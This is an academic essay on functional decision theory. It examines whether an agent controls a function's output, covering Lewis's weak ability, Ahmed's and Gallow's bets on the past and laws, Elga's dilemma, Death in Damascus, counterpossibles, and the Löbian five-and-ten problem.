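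The searching program and the table compute the same function, but on McCarthy's view only the program chooses. This is awkward for FDT, which assigns control by function alone. If choosing depends on how a machine arrives at its output, FDT has left out something that matters. A functional decision theorist can answer that the program chooses and the table merely depends on the result, but she then needs more than the function to explain which of the two is in control.

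None of these accounts requires the program to suppose that f(x) is anything other than "knight". To score castling, the program examines a board with the king and rook on their new squares. That board contains chess pieces but no chess program, so the program never has to consider how castling came about. An FDT agent's hypothetical, by contrast, contains a variable for the output of her own procedure, and she must ask what else would follow if it had a different value.

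### Breaking a law by raising a hand

The compatibilist still has to explain how an agent can be able to do something that would require the laws, the past, or what a machine computes to be different. David Lewis gave the classic answer in 1981, in reply to the following argument. Suppose determinism is true, and Lewis keeps his hand down at a department meeting but is able to raise it. If he had raised it, the laws or the past would have been different. His opponent infers that he is able to change the laws or the past. Because that is absurd, the opponent concludes that Lewis wasn't able to raise his hand.

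Lewis replied that the opponent runs together two abilities:

- the ability to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken;
- the ability to do something such that, if he did it, his act would itself break a law or cause a law to be broken.

He claimed only the first, which he called the weak sense. On his theory of counterfactuals, if he had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before his decision, and then a tiny departure from the actual laws would have let him decide differently. The raised hand would neither have been that departure nor have caused it. Other theorists keep the laws fixed and let the past differ all the way back. This disagreement matters when people bet on the past.

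The distinction depends on rejecting a principle that *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss 2010) sets out: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. Lewis had good reason to reject it. A sailor may be able to reach an island, and it may be true that if she reached it, the wind would have held, but she doesn't make the wind hold by sailing there. Leslie appears to rely on this principle when he says that he can ensure his double's throw. Even if Lewis had granted that the double would throw if Leslie did, he could have denied that Leslie makes the double throw.

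Not all compatibilists are content with Lewis's reply. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles, and that he needs a broadly conditional account of ability to do so. Swenson, in *Compatibilism and Control over the Past*, argues that compatibilists in general have trouble avoiding the conclusion that agents have too much control over the past. An incompatibilist can also find it hard to believe that anybody has even the weak ability. Still, the distinction shows what Lewis needed it to show, that an agent can have ordinary abilities in a deterministic world without any power to cause changes in its laws.

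### From laws to mathematical truths

One could extend this reply to the chess program by saying that it was able to do something else, and that if it had, f(x) would have been "castle". The program wouldn't have caused the mathematical fact, just as Lewis wouldn't have caused the law to fail.

But Lewis's case depends on the laws being contingent, so that there is a possible world in which they are slightly different and his hand goes up. If f is the function that in fact returns "knight" on x, then f(x) is "knight" in every possible world. The program does castle in some worlds, because the machine malfunctions or somebody has altered the code. On Lewis's semantics, we judge what would have happened if it had castled by looking at the closest of these worlds, and f(x) is still "knight" in all of them. So the program had the weak ability with respect to M, the claim that it computes f correctly,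 but not with respect to the output of f.

Taylor and Dennett's approach has the same problem. They evaluate a counterfactual by considering a set of similar worlds, which must include some where the "if" clause holds. But there are no worlds where "f(x) had been 'castle'" holds. They also require a cause and its effect to be logically independent, which they say helps to exclude "1+1=2 causes 2+2=4".

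Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) can reply that agents suppose impossible outputs all the time. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) points out that an impossible output may still seem conceptually possible to an agent who hasn't finished deliberating, and he hopes that she can work out its implications anyway. Her ignorance explains why she can entertain the supposition without obvious confusion, but not what would be true if it held. FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles to explain that.

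Even with such a theory, Lewis's weak sense would be too weak to count as control. On van Inwagen's revised definition, a person can falsify something if she is able to act so that it might be false. Hausmann points out that a barber who is shaving himself can then falsify "2+2=5", merely because he is doing something he can do and the equation is false, yet nobody would say he controls the sum. FDT's defenders need a relation stronger than the weak sense, because the output must in some way depend on the deliberation. It must also be weaker than Lewis's other sense, which requires the act to break the law or cause the breach. Subjunctive dependence is supposed to be that relation, but Lewis's reply does not provide it.

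### One mechanism and its copy

Suppose the compatibilist is right that the program controls its own move. A second machine in another city is running the same code on the same position, and it also moves the knight. Does the first program control the second machine's move?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed one of the best-known compatibilist accounts of control. On their account, an agent has the kind of control that matters for responsibility if her act comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds suitably to reasons. To test this responsiveness, we keep the mechanism the same and vary the reasons. The chess program responds fairly well to reasons, at least in chess. If an opponent's bishop threatens the square the knight would move to, the program lowers the score for that move and may castle instead.

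This test applies to one mechanism at a time. If we move the bishop on the first board only, the first program castles and the second still plays the knight. The second program also responds to reasons, but only to those on its own board. Two responsive mechanisms of the same design are enough to explain why the programs make the same move when the boards match. To conclude that the first program controls the second's move as well as its own, we need a further premise, such as that the two machines contain a single mechanism or that the first program controls f(x) itself. Fischer and Ravizza's account supports neither premise.

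McCarthy's definition has the same limit. If one cuts the first machine's output line and feeds in "castle", the king moves on that board and nothing happens on the other. So the program can castle, but it can't make its copy castle. But McCarthy adds that the answer depends on how one divides the world into machines, and a defender might try to use this to get round the limit. If one counts both computers as a single machine with two output lines that always carry the same signal, that machine can castle on both boards.

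This applies Garrabrant's "I am an algorithm" to hardware, and McCarthy has a reason to resist it. He imagines a Martian who looks at a meeting and sees one machine made of all the heads and another made of all the bodies. A second Martian, who sees several people, can point out that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads. By that standard, two computers that never exchange a signal are two machines. A functional decision theorist has to count machines by what they compute instead, and she can't derive that way of counting from compatibilism about free will.

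### Deciding and finding out

Another response gives up the idea of control and holds that deciding is only a way of learning what one will do. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 post on LessWrong, compares an agent to a passenger who watches the landscape go by and thinks she is driving. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only two worlds are possible, one where both twins cooperate and one where both defect. An agent who "decides" to cooperate has learned that she lives in the first. The post dismisses the remark that the twins sit in separate rooms as empty words, because worlds in which they differ are no more possible than worlds where 1 = 2.

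This removes the need to explain how anyone controls a mathematical truth. It also leaves the agent with little use for advice, as the author partly admits by claiming that the model helps people make better decisions. One commenter objected that drivers do steer cars, and that people readily ask what a driverless car "decided" before it crashed.

The chess program gives some support to the commenter. An engineer could run its code on another computer and learn that f(x) is "knight" before the program computes it, but the knight would not move until the program got its own result. The program's computation, unlike the engineer's, produces the move. This difference is causal, though, and it gives the program control over only one board.

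In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) instead distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question a person is answering. Someone who predicts that she will lose a match is answering whether she will lose, and looks for evidence that her opponent is better, while someone who decides to lose it is answering whether to lose, and looks for reasons in favour of losing. Likewise, the program's score of 0.7 measures how good the position is after the knight move, not the probability that the program will play it. So if deliberation is discovery, the agent discovers what she will do by considering reasons for acting, and "passenger" is the wrong word for her.

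In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Wolfgang Spohn argues that an agent who is deciding what to do has no use for a prediction of her own choice. He thinks a model of her decision should contain no probabilities for the acts she is considering, because they don't help her work out which act is best. Once she has worked that out, she can easily predict what she will do, but the prediction follows from the decision. Spohn infers that her acts have no causes in her own model. An observer's model will include their causes, and Spohn regards neither perspective as more basic. This is how he reconciles freedom with determinism. In *Mystery Agency*, Schwarz finds the same feature of deliberation puzzling, because we assess our options as if they were uncaused interventions, and it is hard to see how anyone could bring about such an intervention.

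Hieronymi thinks that talk of two perspectives causes more confusion than it removes. Suppose a friend who knows a woman well tells her that she will adopt a certain child, and she believes it. She hasn't yet decided, because she doesn't see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction grows, and she never has to put it out of her mind to decide. Her future is "open" in the sense that it depends on her decision, even when she is certain what she will decide.

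If Hieronymi is right, a prisoner can be sure that she and her twin will both cooperate and still have a decision to make, because being certain of her decision function's output doesn't prevent her from producing it. Hieronymi adds that a person who settles whether to act needn't seriously consider a future in which she doesn't, just as someone who settles whether two times two is four needn't seriously consider its being something else. This partly answers the worry that choosing requires belief in impossible alternatives, but an FDT agent still has to assign a value to the output she will not return.

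Spohn uses his principle to argue for causal decision theory. If an agent's acts have no causes in her model, they can be evidence only for what they bring about, so her act is no evidence of what an earlier predictor did. An FDT agent's graph violates the principle as stated, because an arrow runs into her act from the output of her decision function. But she could apply the principle to the output instead, assigning it no probability while she computes it and taking into account everything that depends on it, including her twin's act. Spohn leaves the causes of an act out of the model because the act is what the agent is deciding. A functional decision theorist will say that the agent is deciding the output, and Spohn's principle can't show which description is correct.

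## Bets on the past, and whether causal theories share the problem

An FDT agent must evaluate an output that her decision function could not have returned. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists face much the same problem, because CDT requires a deterministic agent to compare several acts when she can perform only one. They think that any principled reason to deny that she controls her function's output is also a reason to deny that she controls her own act, so the difficulty can't favour either theory.

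This reply works only if a causal decision theorist also has to suppose something impossible. The philosopher Arif Ahmed invented a bet that tests this, because its payoff depends on the facts that determine what the agent will do.

### A bet she is sure to lose

In Ahmed's example, Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P on it, and Alice must take one of two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
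|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suppose Alice is certain that determinism is true and that nothing she does affects the past. Let P be the proposition that the past was such that it would cause her to take Bet 2. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The other two results can't happen, but a causal decision theorist uses all four to evaluate the bets. Let p be Alice's probability for P, which is the same for both bets because neither affects the past.

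- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT values Bet 1 at $9 more than Bet 2, whatever p is. If Alice knows that she will take Bet 1, her p is zero. She then expects to lose $1, and she accepts this because she thinks Bet 2 would have lost her $10. An evidential decision theorist values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, so takes Bet 2. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed (2014) concludes that the case refutes CDT.

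In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz thinks much of the force of Ahmed's argument comes from its wording. If P is just the proposition that the past causes Alice to take Bet 2, then P implies that she takes Bet 2, and she can make P false by taking Bet 1. On that reading, a causal decision theorist takes Bet 2 as well. She also takes Bet 2 if Bob settles the bet by watching which one she picks, because her payoff then depends causally on her act.

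In Ahmed's more precise version, P is the proposition that the state of the world long ago, together with the actual laws, entails that Alice takes Bet 2. Schwarz compares this to a bet that everything is as it actually is. Nobody could lose that bet. But if Alice takes it and asks what would have happened if she had bet the other way, the answer is that her bet would have been different from what it actually is, so she would have won. The word "actual" changes its meaning between the two questions. To avoid the shift, P should be defined by a list of the possible ancient states that lead to Bet 2 under some stated set of laws. Alice then has no causal control over P. Schwarz leans towards Bet 1 in this version, because P is in effect a prediction of her act and he takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

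So Ahmed's bet probably won't persuade a committed two-boxer. Schwarz is more troubled by a similar bet on the laws of nature, and calls it the real challenge to CDT.

### The past, the laws and what follows from them

An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws of nature, so it seems that she should hold both fixed when she considers an act. But as Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail what she will do. To imagine doing anything else, she has to let the laws differ, let the past differ, or hold both fixed without inferring what they entail.

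Lewis lets the laws differ, through the tiny departure from them just before the act that philosophers call a small miracle. An agent who supposes in this way keeps the past fixed, so she takes Bet 1 in Ahmed's example. She does worse when she bets on the laws. Gallow (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, describes an agent who is certain that there are never any miracles and must choose between these bets:

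| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should take A and collect $10. But if she is about to take A, she thinks taking B would have required a miracle and so would have paid $11. If she is about to take B, she thinks taking A would have required a miracle and so would have paid nothing. B looks better to her in both cases, so she takes it and gets $1.

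Dorr (2016) argues in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that if someone had acted otherwise, the actual laws would still have held and the past would have been different all the way back, though usually only very slightly until shortly before the act. An agent who reasons this way takes Bet 2 in Ahmed's example and Bet A in Gallow's. But Gallow can replace "no miracle" in the table with "the universe began in state S", where S is the exact state in which the agent knows it began. She then thinks that the option she rejects would have required a different beginning, and she takes B again. Dorr suggests that we shouldn't trust our judgements about such outlandish choices.

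Schwarz has a different worry about Dorr's approach. Even if P would have been true had Alice taken Bet 2, her taking it would not have made P true, and he doesn't see why the counterfactual alone should make Bet 2 a good choice. One could raise the same objection to FDT.

Gallow wants to keep both the past and the laws. He holds that if the agent had chosen otherwise, there would have been no miracle, and that if she had chosen otherwise, the universe would have begun in the same state. But he denies that we may combine these into the claim that both would have been so. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One model contains her choice and whether there is a miracle, and another contains her choice and the initial state. No model may contain all three, because every combination of its variables' values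 must be possible, and the laws and the initial state together allow only one choice. With Gallow's counterfactuals, CDT recommends A in both versions.

In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz raises eleven objections to this. One is that an agent should apparently accept a favourable bet on the laws and a favourable bet on the initial state, yet Gallow's theory gives no answer about a single bet that combines the two. In another, Schwarz describes the laws except for an unknown parameter, and argues that on Gallow's theory, if someone had bet that a certain past event never happened, it would never have happened. The objection about combined bets seems more basic to me, because Gallow avoids an impossible supposition only by never letting the agent consider all of it at once.

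Williamson and Sandgren (2021) go further in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One of their two proposals adds impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals, so that an agent can suppose she acts otherwise while the laws stay the same. Schwarz once suggested something similar. So some defenders of CDT have chosen to reason about impossibilities to handle unusual bets, whereas an FDT agent does it whenever she considers an option she will reject.

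### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that the trouble is not specific to any one account of counterfactuals. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws are true. An agent thinks D is more likely than not, and she can raise her hand or keep it down. Elga gives her two decision problems.

In the first case, raising her hand endorses D, keeping it down denies D, and she cares only about being right. It seems clear that she should raise it.

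In the second, she cares about a proposition H, which says that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was such that the laws in D would lead to her raising her hand now. She strongly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the million dollars. A causal decision theorist keeps her hand down, because she can't affect what happened in 1900.

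Elga shows that no theory can give both answers if it values each option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it, as the usual forms of CDT and EDT do. The proof comes down to three comparisons:

1. Supposing she raises her hand, D is no more likely than H, because if D is true and she raises her hand, H is true as well.
2. H is no more likely supposing she raises her hand than supposing she keeps it down. Otherwise, if she cared enough about H, raising her hand would be the better choice in the second problem.
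3. Supposing she keeps her hand down, H is no more likely than the falsity of D, because if H and D were both true she would raise it.

So D is no more likely to be true if she raises her hand than to be false if she keeps it down. But to endorse D in the first problem, she needs it to be more likely.

Elga considers several ways to avoid the problem and doesn't choose between them. A causal decision theorist might deny that these are genuine decisions, use different kinds of supposition for different problems, or bring in impossible worlds. Evidential and functional decision theorists are under less pressure because they aren't committed to two-boxing, so they don't have to accept the second comparison.

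Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by arguing that the proof wrongly starts the agent with the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco treats the laws as an extremely accurate predictor, so as the agent forms an expectation about whether she will raise her hand, she becomes confident that the laws predicted the same thing. If her probabilities shift like this as she deliberates, she may evaluate the two problems with different probabilities for H. The second comparison would then no longer connect with the other two.

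This may block the proof, but it doesn't help a causal decision theorist who relies on small miracles. Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that she never prefers asserting a deterministic theory to denying it, whatever her probabilities. If the theory is true and she is going to assert it, she thinks that denying it would have required a miracle, and that the miracle would have made her denial true too.

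Kment himself proposes holding fixed everything the agent thinks her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If she is certain that these facts leave her act open, the proposal gives the same answers as CDT. If she is certain that they settle her act, assuming that an option is compatible with them means assuming that they lead to it, and she should follow EDT. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average. Alice is certain of determinism, so she takes Bet 2.

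By the same rule, an agent who is certain of determinism takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Kment accepts that the theory departs from orthodox CDT in some cases of this kind, and replaces the usual dominance principle with a restricted one. The theory has the odd result that two people facing the same predictor, with the same record of success, should choose differently because only one believes in determinism. Still, Kment supports one-boxing without assuming anything about the output of a function.

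### Death in Damascus and the refused coin

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT relies on "impossible interventions" wherever there is an accurate predictor, not just in bets on the past. They say that when a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box while the prediction stays the same, she changes her act but holds the output of her decision function fixed. They compare this to imagining that a well-functioning calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

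Their main example is a version of Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous. Death meets an agent in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book lists where she will be, based on a perfect prediction. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Since Death will be wherever she goes, an FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000.

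A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus and would rather flee, but once she expects to flee, she would rather stay. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that she settle on probabilities at which both options look equally good. Let s be her probability that she stays, and so also her probability that Death is in Damascus.

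- Stay: (1 − s) × 1,000,000
- Flee: s × 1,000,000 − 1,000

These are equal when s is 0.5005, and each option is then worth $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, apparently because they count staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of counting the journey as a loss.)

Now someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so if she uses it to choose where to go, she has a 50% chance of surviving. By her calculation, using the coin is also worth $499,500, no more than the options she already has. So she refuses to pay the dollar, even though she knows she will die without the coin.

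Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal decision theorists don't accept that CDT goes wrong in such cases. He also says that the versions of CDT that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms developed certainly don't evaluate ordinary options by supposing anything impossible, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either. When he considers what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing too.

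Schwarz seems to be right on this point. In some possible world, the agent's brain works slightly differently, she takes one box, and yesterday's prediction is wrong. In that world she either computes a different function or makes a mistake in computing her own, and arithmetic is unchanged. A faulty calculator can likewise show 3159. This is impossible only if we insist that the calculator is working properly, and a causal decision theorist doesn't have to insist on the equivalent for the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares's better complaint is that these are the wrong possible worlds to consult. The case of the refused coin supports that complaint, because the agent is sure that Death will find her but values her options as if she had about an even chance of escaping.

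Demski replies on behalf of FDT that if physics is mathematics, then counterfactuals about physical events are also counterfactuals about mathematics. If the universe is a single program running from a single starting state, the claim that the agent takes one box is a claim about what this program computes. If she takes both, that claim is as false as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". There is no possible world where the program gives a different result, so she can't appeal to one.

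But a causal decision theorist can question whether the universe had to be this program. If it could have been a program with a slightly different starting state or rules, she can consider that program instead, much as Dorr considers a different past and Lewis different laws. Demski's rejoinder therefore depends on the stronger claim that our physics could not have been different, which most causal decision theorists will reject.

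If they did accept it, the same would be true of ordinary counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if someone had dropped a glass. We are fairly good at judging those, so a functional decision theorist could be encouraged that some counterpossibles are manageable. However, we judge the glass case by following the causal effects of dropping it, and that method gives us no reason to change an earlier prediction.

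### If both theories have the problem

If CDT turns out to need impossible suppositions, its defenders could no longer reject FDT merely for using them. But that would only remove an objection to FDT, and it would most obviously help EDT. An evidential agent conditions on acts she is still unsure about, so she needs no counterfactuals. She wins Ahmed's bet and both of Gallow's, and she buys the coin.

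FDT may not even win Ahmed's bet. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to imagine a different output while otherwise respecting the laws of nature. Alice could keep the ancient past and the laws, and change only what follows from them. If P says that the past leads to Bet 2, its truth depends partly on what her function returns, so she can suppose that the output is "Bet 2" and that P is true. But if P is a bare list of ancient states, as Schwarz recommends, whether the world was in one of those states doesn't seem to depend on her function. Which states are on the list might still depend on her function, because whoever wrote the list had to work out what Alice would do in each case, as a predictor would. FDT's advice may therefore depend on how Bob got his slip of paper, and the theory's equation can't settle this because it takes the graph of dependence as given.

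The 2026 post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* draws a distinction that also weakens the comparison between the two theories. Every agent imagines options she won't take, but according to the post, an agent who follows a standard theory could make such an option real by choosing it. An FDT agent sometimes imagines that her act would make her own situation impossible. For instance, she may imagine that if she refused to pay a blackmailer, he would never have sent the letter she is holding. The post describes this as a further metaphysical commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares see only a practical difference. In their view, causal agents imagine defeating the predictor and FDT agents imagine having seen something else, and neither ever happens.

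The post is too generous to CDT. Alice rejects Bet 2 because she thinks it would lose her $10, but she could not lose the $10 by taking it, since P would then be true. Unlike the FDT agent with the letter, though, she doesn't have to suppose that anything she has seen is false. This difference counts against FDT only when the agent has already observed something that depends on her choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma and the original Newcomb's problem, the agent hasn't, so both of her hypotheticals fit everything she has observed.

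## What it means to suppose that a function had a different output

Even when both of an FDT agent's hypotheticals fit everything she has observed, one of them contains a mathematical falsehood. If her decision function returns "one box", imagining that it returns "both boxes" is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Working out what else would be true under such a supposition is harder than stating it.

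The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to read the supposition that 6288 + 1048 equals some number other than 7336. Read literally, it leads to a contradiction, because subtracting 1048 from both sides makes 6288 equal to a different number. Milder readings change the notation, so that "+" might stand for another operation, "1048" might stand for another number, or the right-hand side might be in base 16. These worlds are easy to describe, but in all of them the sum we mean by "6288 + 1048" is still 7336. Another reading lets "+" work normally except on this one pair of numbers. Then (1 + 6288) + 1047 is 7336 while 6288 + (1 + 1047) is not, so "+" no longer stands for addition.

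An FDT agent has similar choices. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to use the literal reading, in which she keeps the function she has and imagines it returning different outputs. She could instead imagine that "FDT" names some other procedure, or that her procedure has a special exception for today's problem.

### Schwarz's three worries

Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he knows of no good model for supposing impossible propositions, and gives three reasons for concern.

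One problem with supposing that a function had a different output is that everything follows from a contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. She accepts that whatever follows mathematically from her supposition would be true if the supposition were. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing when in fact it recommends one-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. An agent can't calculate an expected payoff from that supposition.

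He also doubts that the agent's revised credences would still be probabilities. If they were, she would be certain of everything entailed by what she is certain of. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while imagining the false output, since she could hardly calculate anything without it. But elementary arithmetic entails that the output is not the one she is imagining. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want to borrow a representation theorem from James Joyce, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that an agent's credences are still probabilities when she supposes something.

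His remaining worry is what to hold fixed. We have a fair idea of how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but a function's output is not an event at a place and time. Suppose an agent's function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem and "smoke" in the smoking lesion problem. When she imagines it returning "both boxes" in the first, she needs to know whether it still returns "smoke" in the second. If it doesn't, she may reject two-boxing because of what she would lose by not smoking, which is a separate problem she faces on a different day.

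Will MacAskill gives a more extreme version of this problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. To imagine the closest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he says he has to change the laws of physics, because they rely on mathematics. Either mathematics as a whole is radically different there or every mathematical statement is true. He imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. If supposing a false output leads to such a world, an FDT agent will prefer whichever option she is actually going to take, because every other option leaves nothing of value. MacAskill thinks FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory until somebody explains which impossible worlds she should consider.

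### Are all counterpossibles true?

Philosophers were arguing about counterpossibles long before FDT. On David Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" clause holds in all the closest worlds where its "if" clause does. The "if" clause of a counterpossible holds in no possible world, so no world can make the conditional false. It is true by default, just as "every unicorn in the room is asleep" is true because there are no unicorns. Timothy Williamson, the Oxford logician (not the co-author of *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*), has defended this view at length. It keeps the logic of counterfactuals simple and fits the way mathematicians argue from suppositions they mean to refute. He thinks we resist it out of habit. Once we accept that B would be true if A were, we reject the claim that B would be false if A were true. On his view, this habit is reliable only when A is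 possible, because both claims are true when A is impossible.

Daniel Nolan, Franz Berto, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno are among those who disagree. Nolan's best-known example is about Thomas Hobbes, who believed that he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have. To account for such judgements, these philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones. An impossible world needn't contain everything that follows from what is true in it, so Hobbes can square the circle in a world that has no round squares.

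FDT has a problem if Lewis and Williamson are right and its hypotheticals are meant as ordinary counterfactuals. Every claim about what would happen if the agent took the option she rejects would then be true, including that she would be rich and that she would have nothing. Even if Lewis and Williamson are wrong, FDT needs some impossible worlds to be closer than others. In some of these worlds the agent's function returns "both boxes" and the predictor predicted "both boxes", and in others it returns "both boxes" but the predictor predicted "one box". FDT needs the worlds where the prediction is correct to be closer. But someone who measures closeness by how much of the actual world stays the same might well choose the worlds where it is wrong, because the contents of the box don't change there. That choice gives the causal decision theorist's answer. The example of Hobbes doesn't help,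 because we leave the children as they are on the grounds that they have nothing to do with the circle, and the two sides disagree about whether the prediction has anything to do with the function.

The more recent blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether a predictor's algorithm would have had a different output in the impossible world where the agent's did, unless the predictor is simulating her exactly. If the agent and the predictor compute the same function on the same input, there is only one output to vary, and nobody has to say how a change in one mathematical fact would affect another. The objection is much stronger when the predictor uses some other method, as most real predictors would.

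### Scratch paper, graphs and mathematicians

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which can leave out almost everything. An agent who writes "output: both boxes" doesn't have to write down everything that follows from it, so she needn't reach a contradiction. But she does need to know which consequences to write down.

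Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to give the agent a general operator that takes any logical sentence, true or false, and revises the agent's probabilities to represent a world where the sentence holds. The agent could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't define such an operator, so "Functional Decision Theory" takes as given a graph of what depends on what.

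The graph deals with Schwarz's worries better than he allows. Suppose it has a variable for the sum 6288 + 1048, with arrows from it to the displays of two calculators. Setting the sum to 3159 changes both displays to 3159. It doesn't change the laws of physics or the sum 6288 + 1049, because no arrows lead to them. The agent doesn't end up inferring every statement from the false sum, because she follows arrows instead of drawing logical consequences. Her probabilities are also coherent, as long as she treats the variables as labels that can take any combination of values. They become incoherent only if she adds the axioms of arithmetic to her model and requires the sum to obey them.

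But someone still has to decide which arrows to draw, and drawing them won't satisfy a critic who thinks it is meaningless to suppose that a function had a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims like "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. To test this argument, imagine a mathematician who is about to read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

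Before someone reads the proof of a hypothesis, she can suppose that the hypothesis is false, which it might be for all she knows, and ask what else would then be likely. A detective reasons in the same way when he asks who else had a key if the butler is innocent. Once she has followed the proof, she knows that the hypothesis is true. To ask how things would be if it were false, she has to give up some step of the proof, and she can't tell from her earlier practice which one. Being able to reason about an open question therefore doesn't show that one can reason about a known falsehood.

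The FDT agent is usually in the later position. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that she is almost certain to work out that she takes one box, since the argument is easy to follow. A defender could reply that she hasn't worked it out while she is still deliberating, and that she could condition on each output in turn. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this evidential version of FDT in a footnote, but say they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. Conditioning would also bring back an old problem, because learning that her function returns "smoke" would be evidence of a lesion, as *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out, and FDT was supposed to ignore that sort of evidence.

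A better reply is that the agent doesn't need a theory of all counterpossibles. She only has to judge how somebody's prediction of her would change, and people seem reasonably good at this. That may be because we have some grasp of counterpossibles, or because we are imagining having been slightly different people, which is possible.

### The five-and-ten problem

Soares and Fallenstein consider proof search as well as graphs. An agent that uses proof search doesn't need a graph, because it works out for itself what follows from each of its possible outputs. But this method runs into trouble even with a decision as simple as choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

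In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two short programs to illustrate the problem. The universe, U, returns 5 if the agent returns 5 and 10 if the agent returns 10. The agent, A, has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would expect it to find no such proof and return 10.

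In fact it takes the five, provided that it searches for long enough. The "if … then" in these sentences is the one used in formal logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". Now reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then A eventually finds a proof of it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
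3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent's formal system is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself. That would be harmless but for a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

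□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb showed that if a system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The system can therefore prove such a statement only for sentences it already proves, even though we trust it to prove only truths. Here it can prove the statement for P, so it can prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the five dollars.

P is true, so the agent has not made a logical mistake. Its error is to treat P as information about what it would get by taking the ten, because the second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. More thinking won't correct the error, and neither will experience, since the agent never takes the ten and finds out what happens.

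The agent's rule requires a proof to take the five and takes the ten by default, but the same problem arises under a rule that treats the two acts alike. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) has the agent find a provable payoff for each act and take the act with the higher one. Suppose the agent looks for a proof of "if I take the ten, I get 0" before it looks for any other payoff from the ten, and knows that it does. If it were provable that the agent takes the five, it would be provable that it doesn't take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get 0" would be provable too. The agent would find that proof first, record a payoff of 0 for the ten, and take the five. So if it is provable that the agent takes the five, it does take the five. Because the agent knows its search order, this conditional is itself provable, and by Löb's theorem it is then provable that the agent takes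 the five.

An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the ten in this example, because the honest proof is very short. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a more complicated universe makes the honest proof longer without lengthening the spurious one much.

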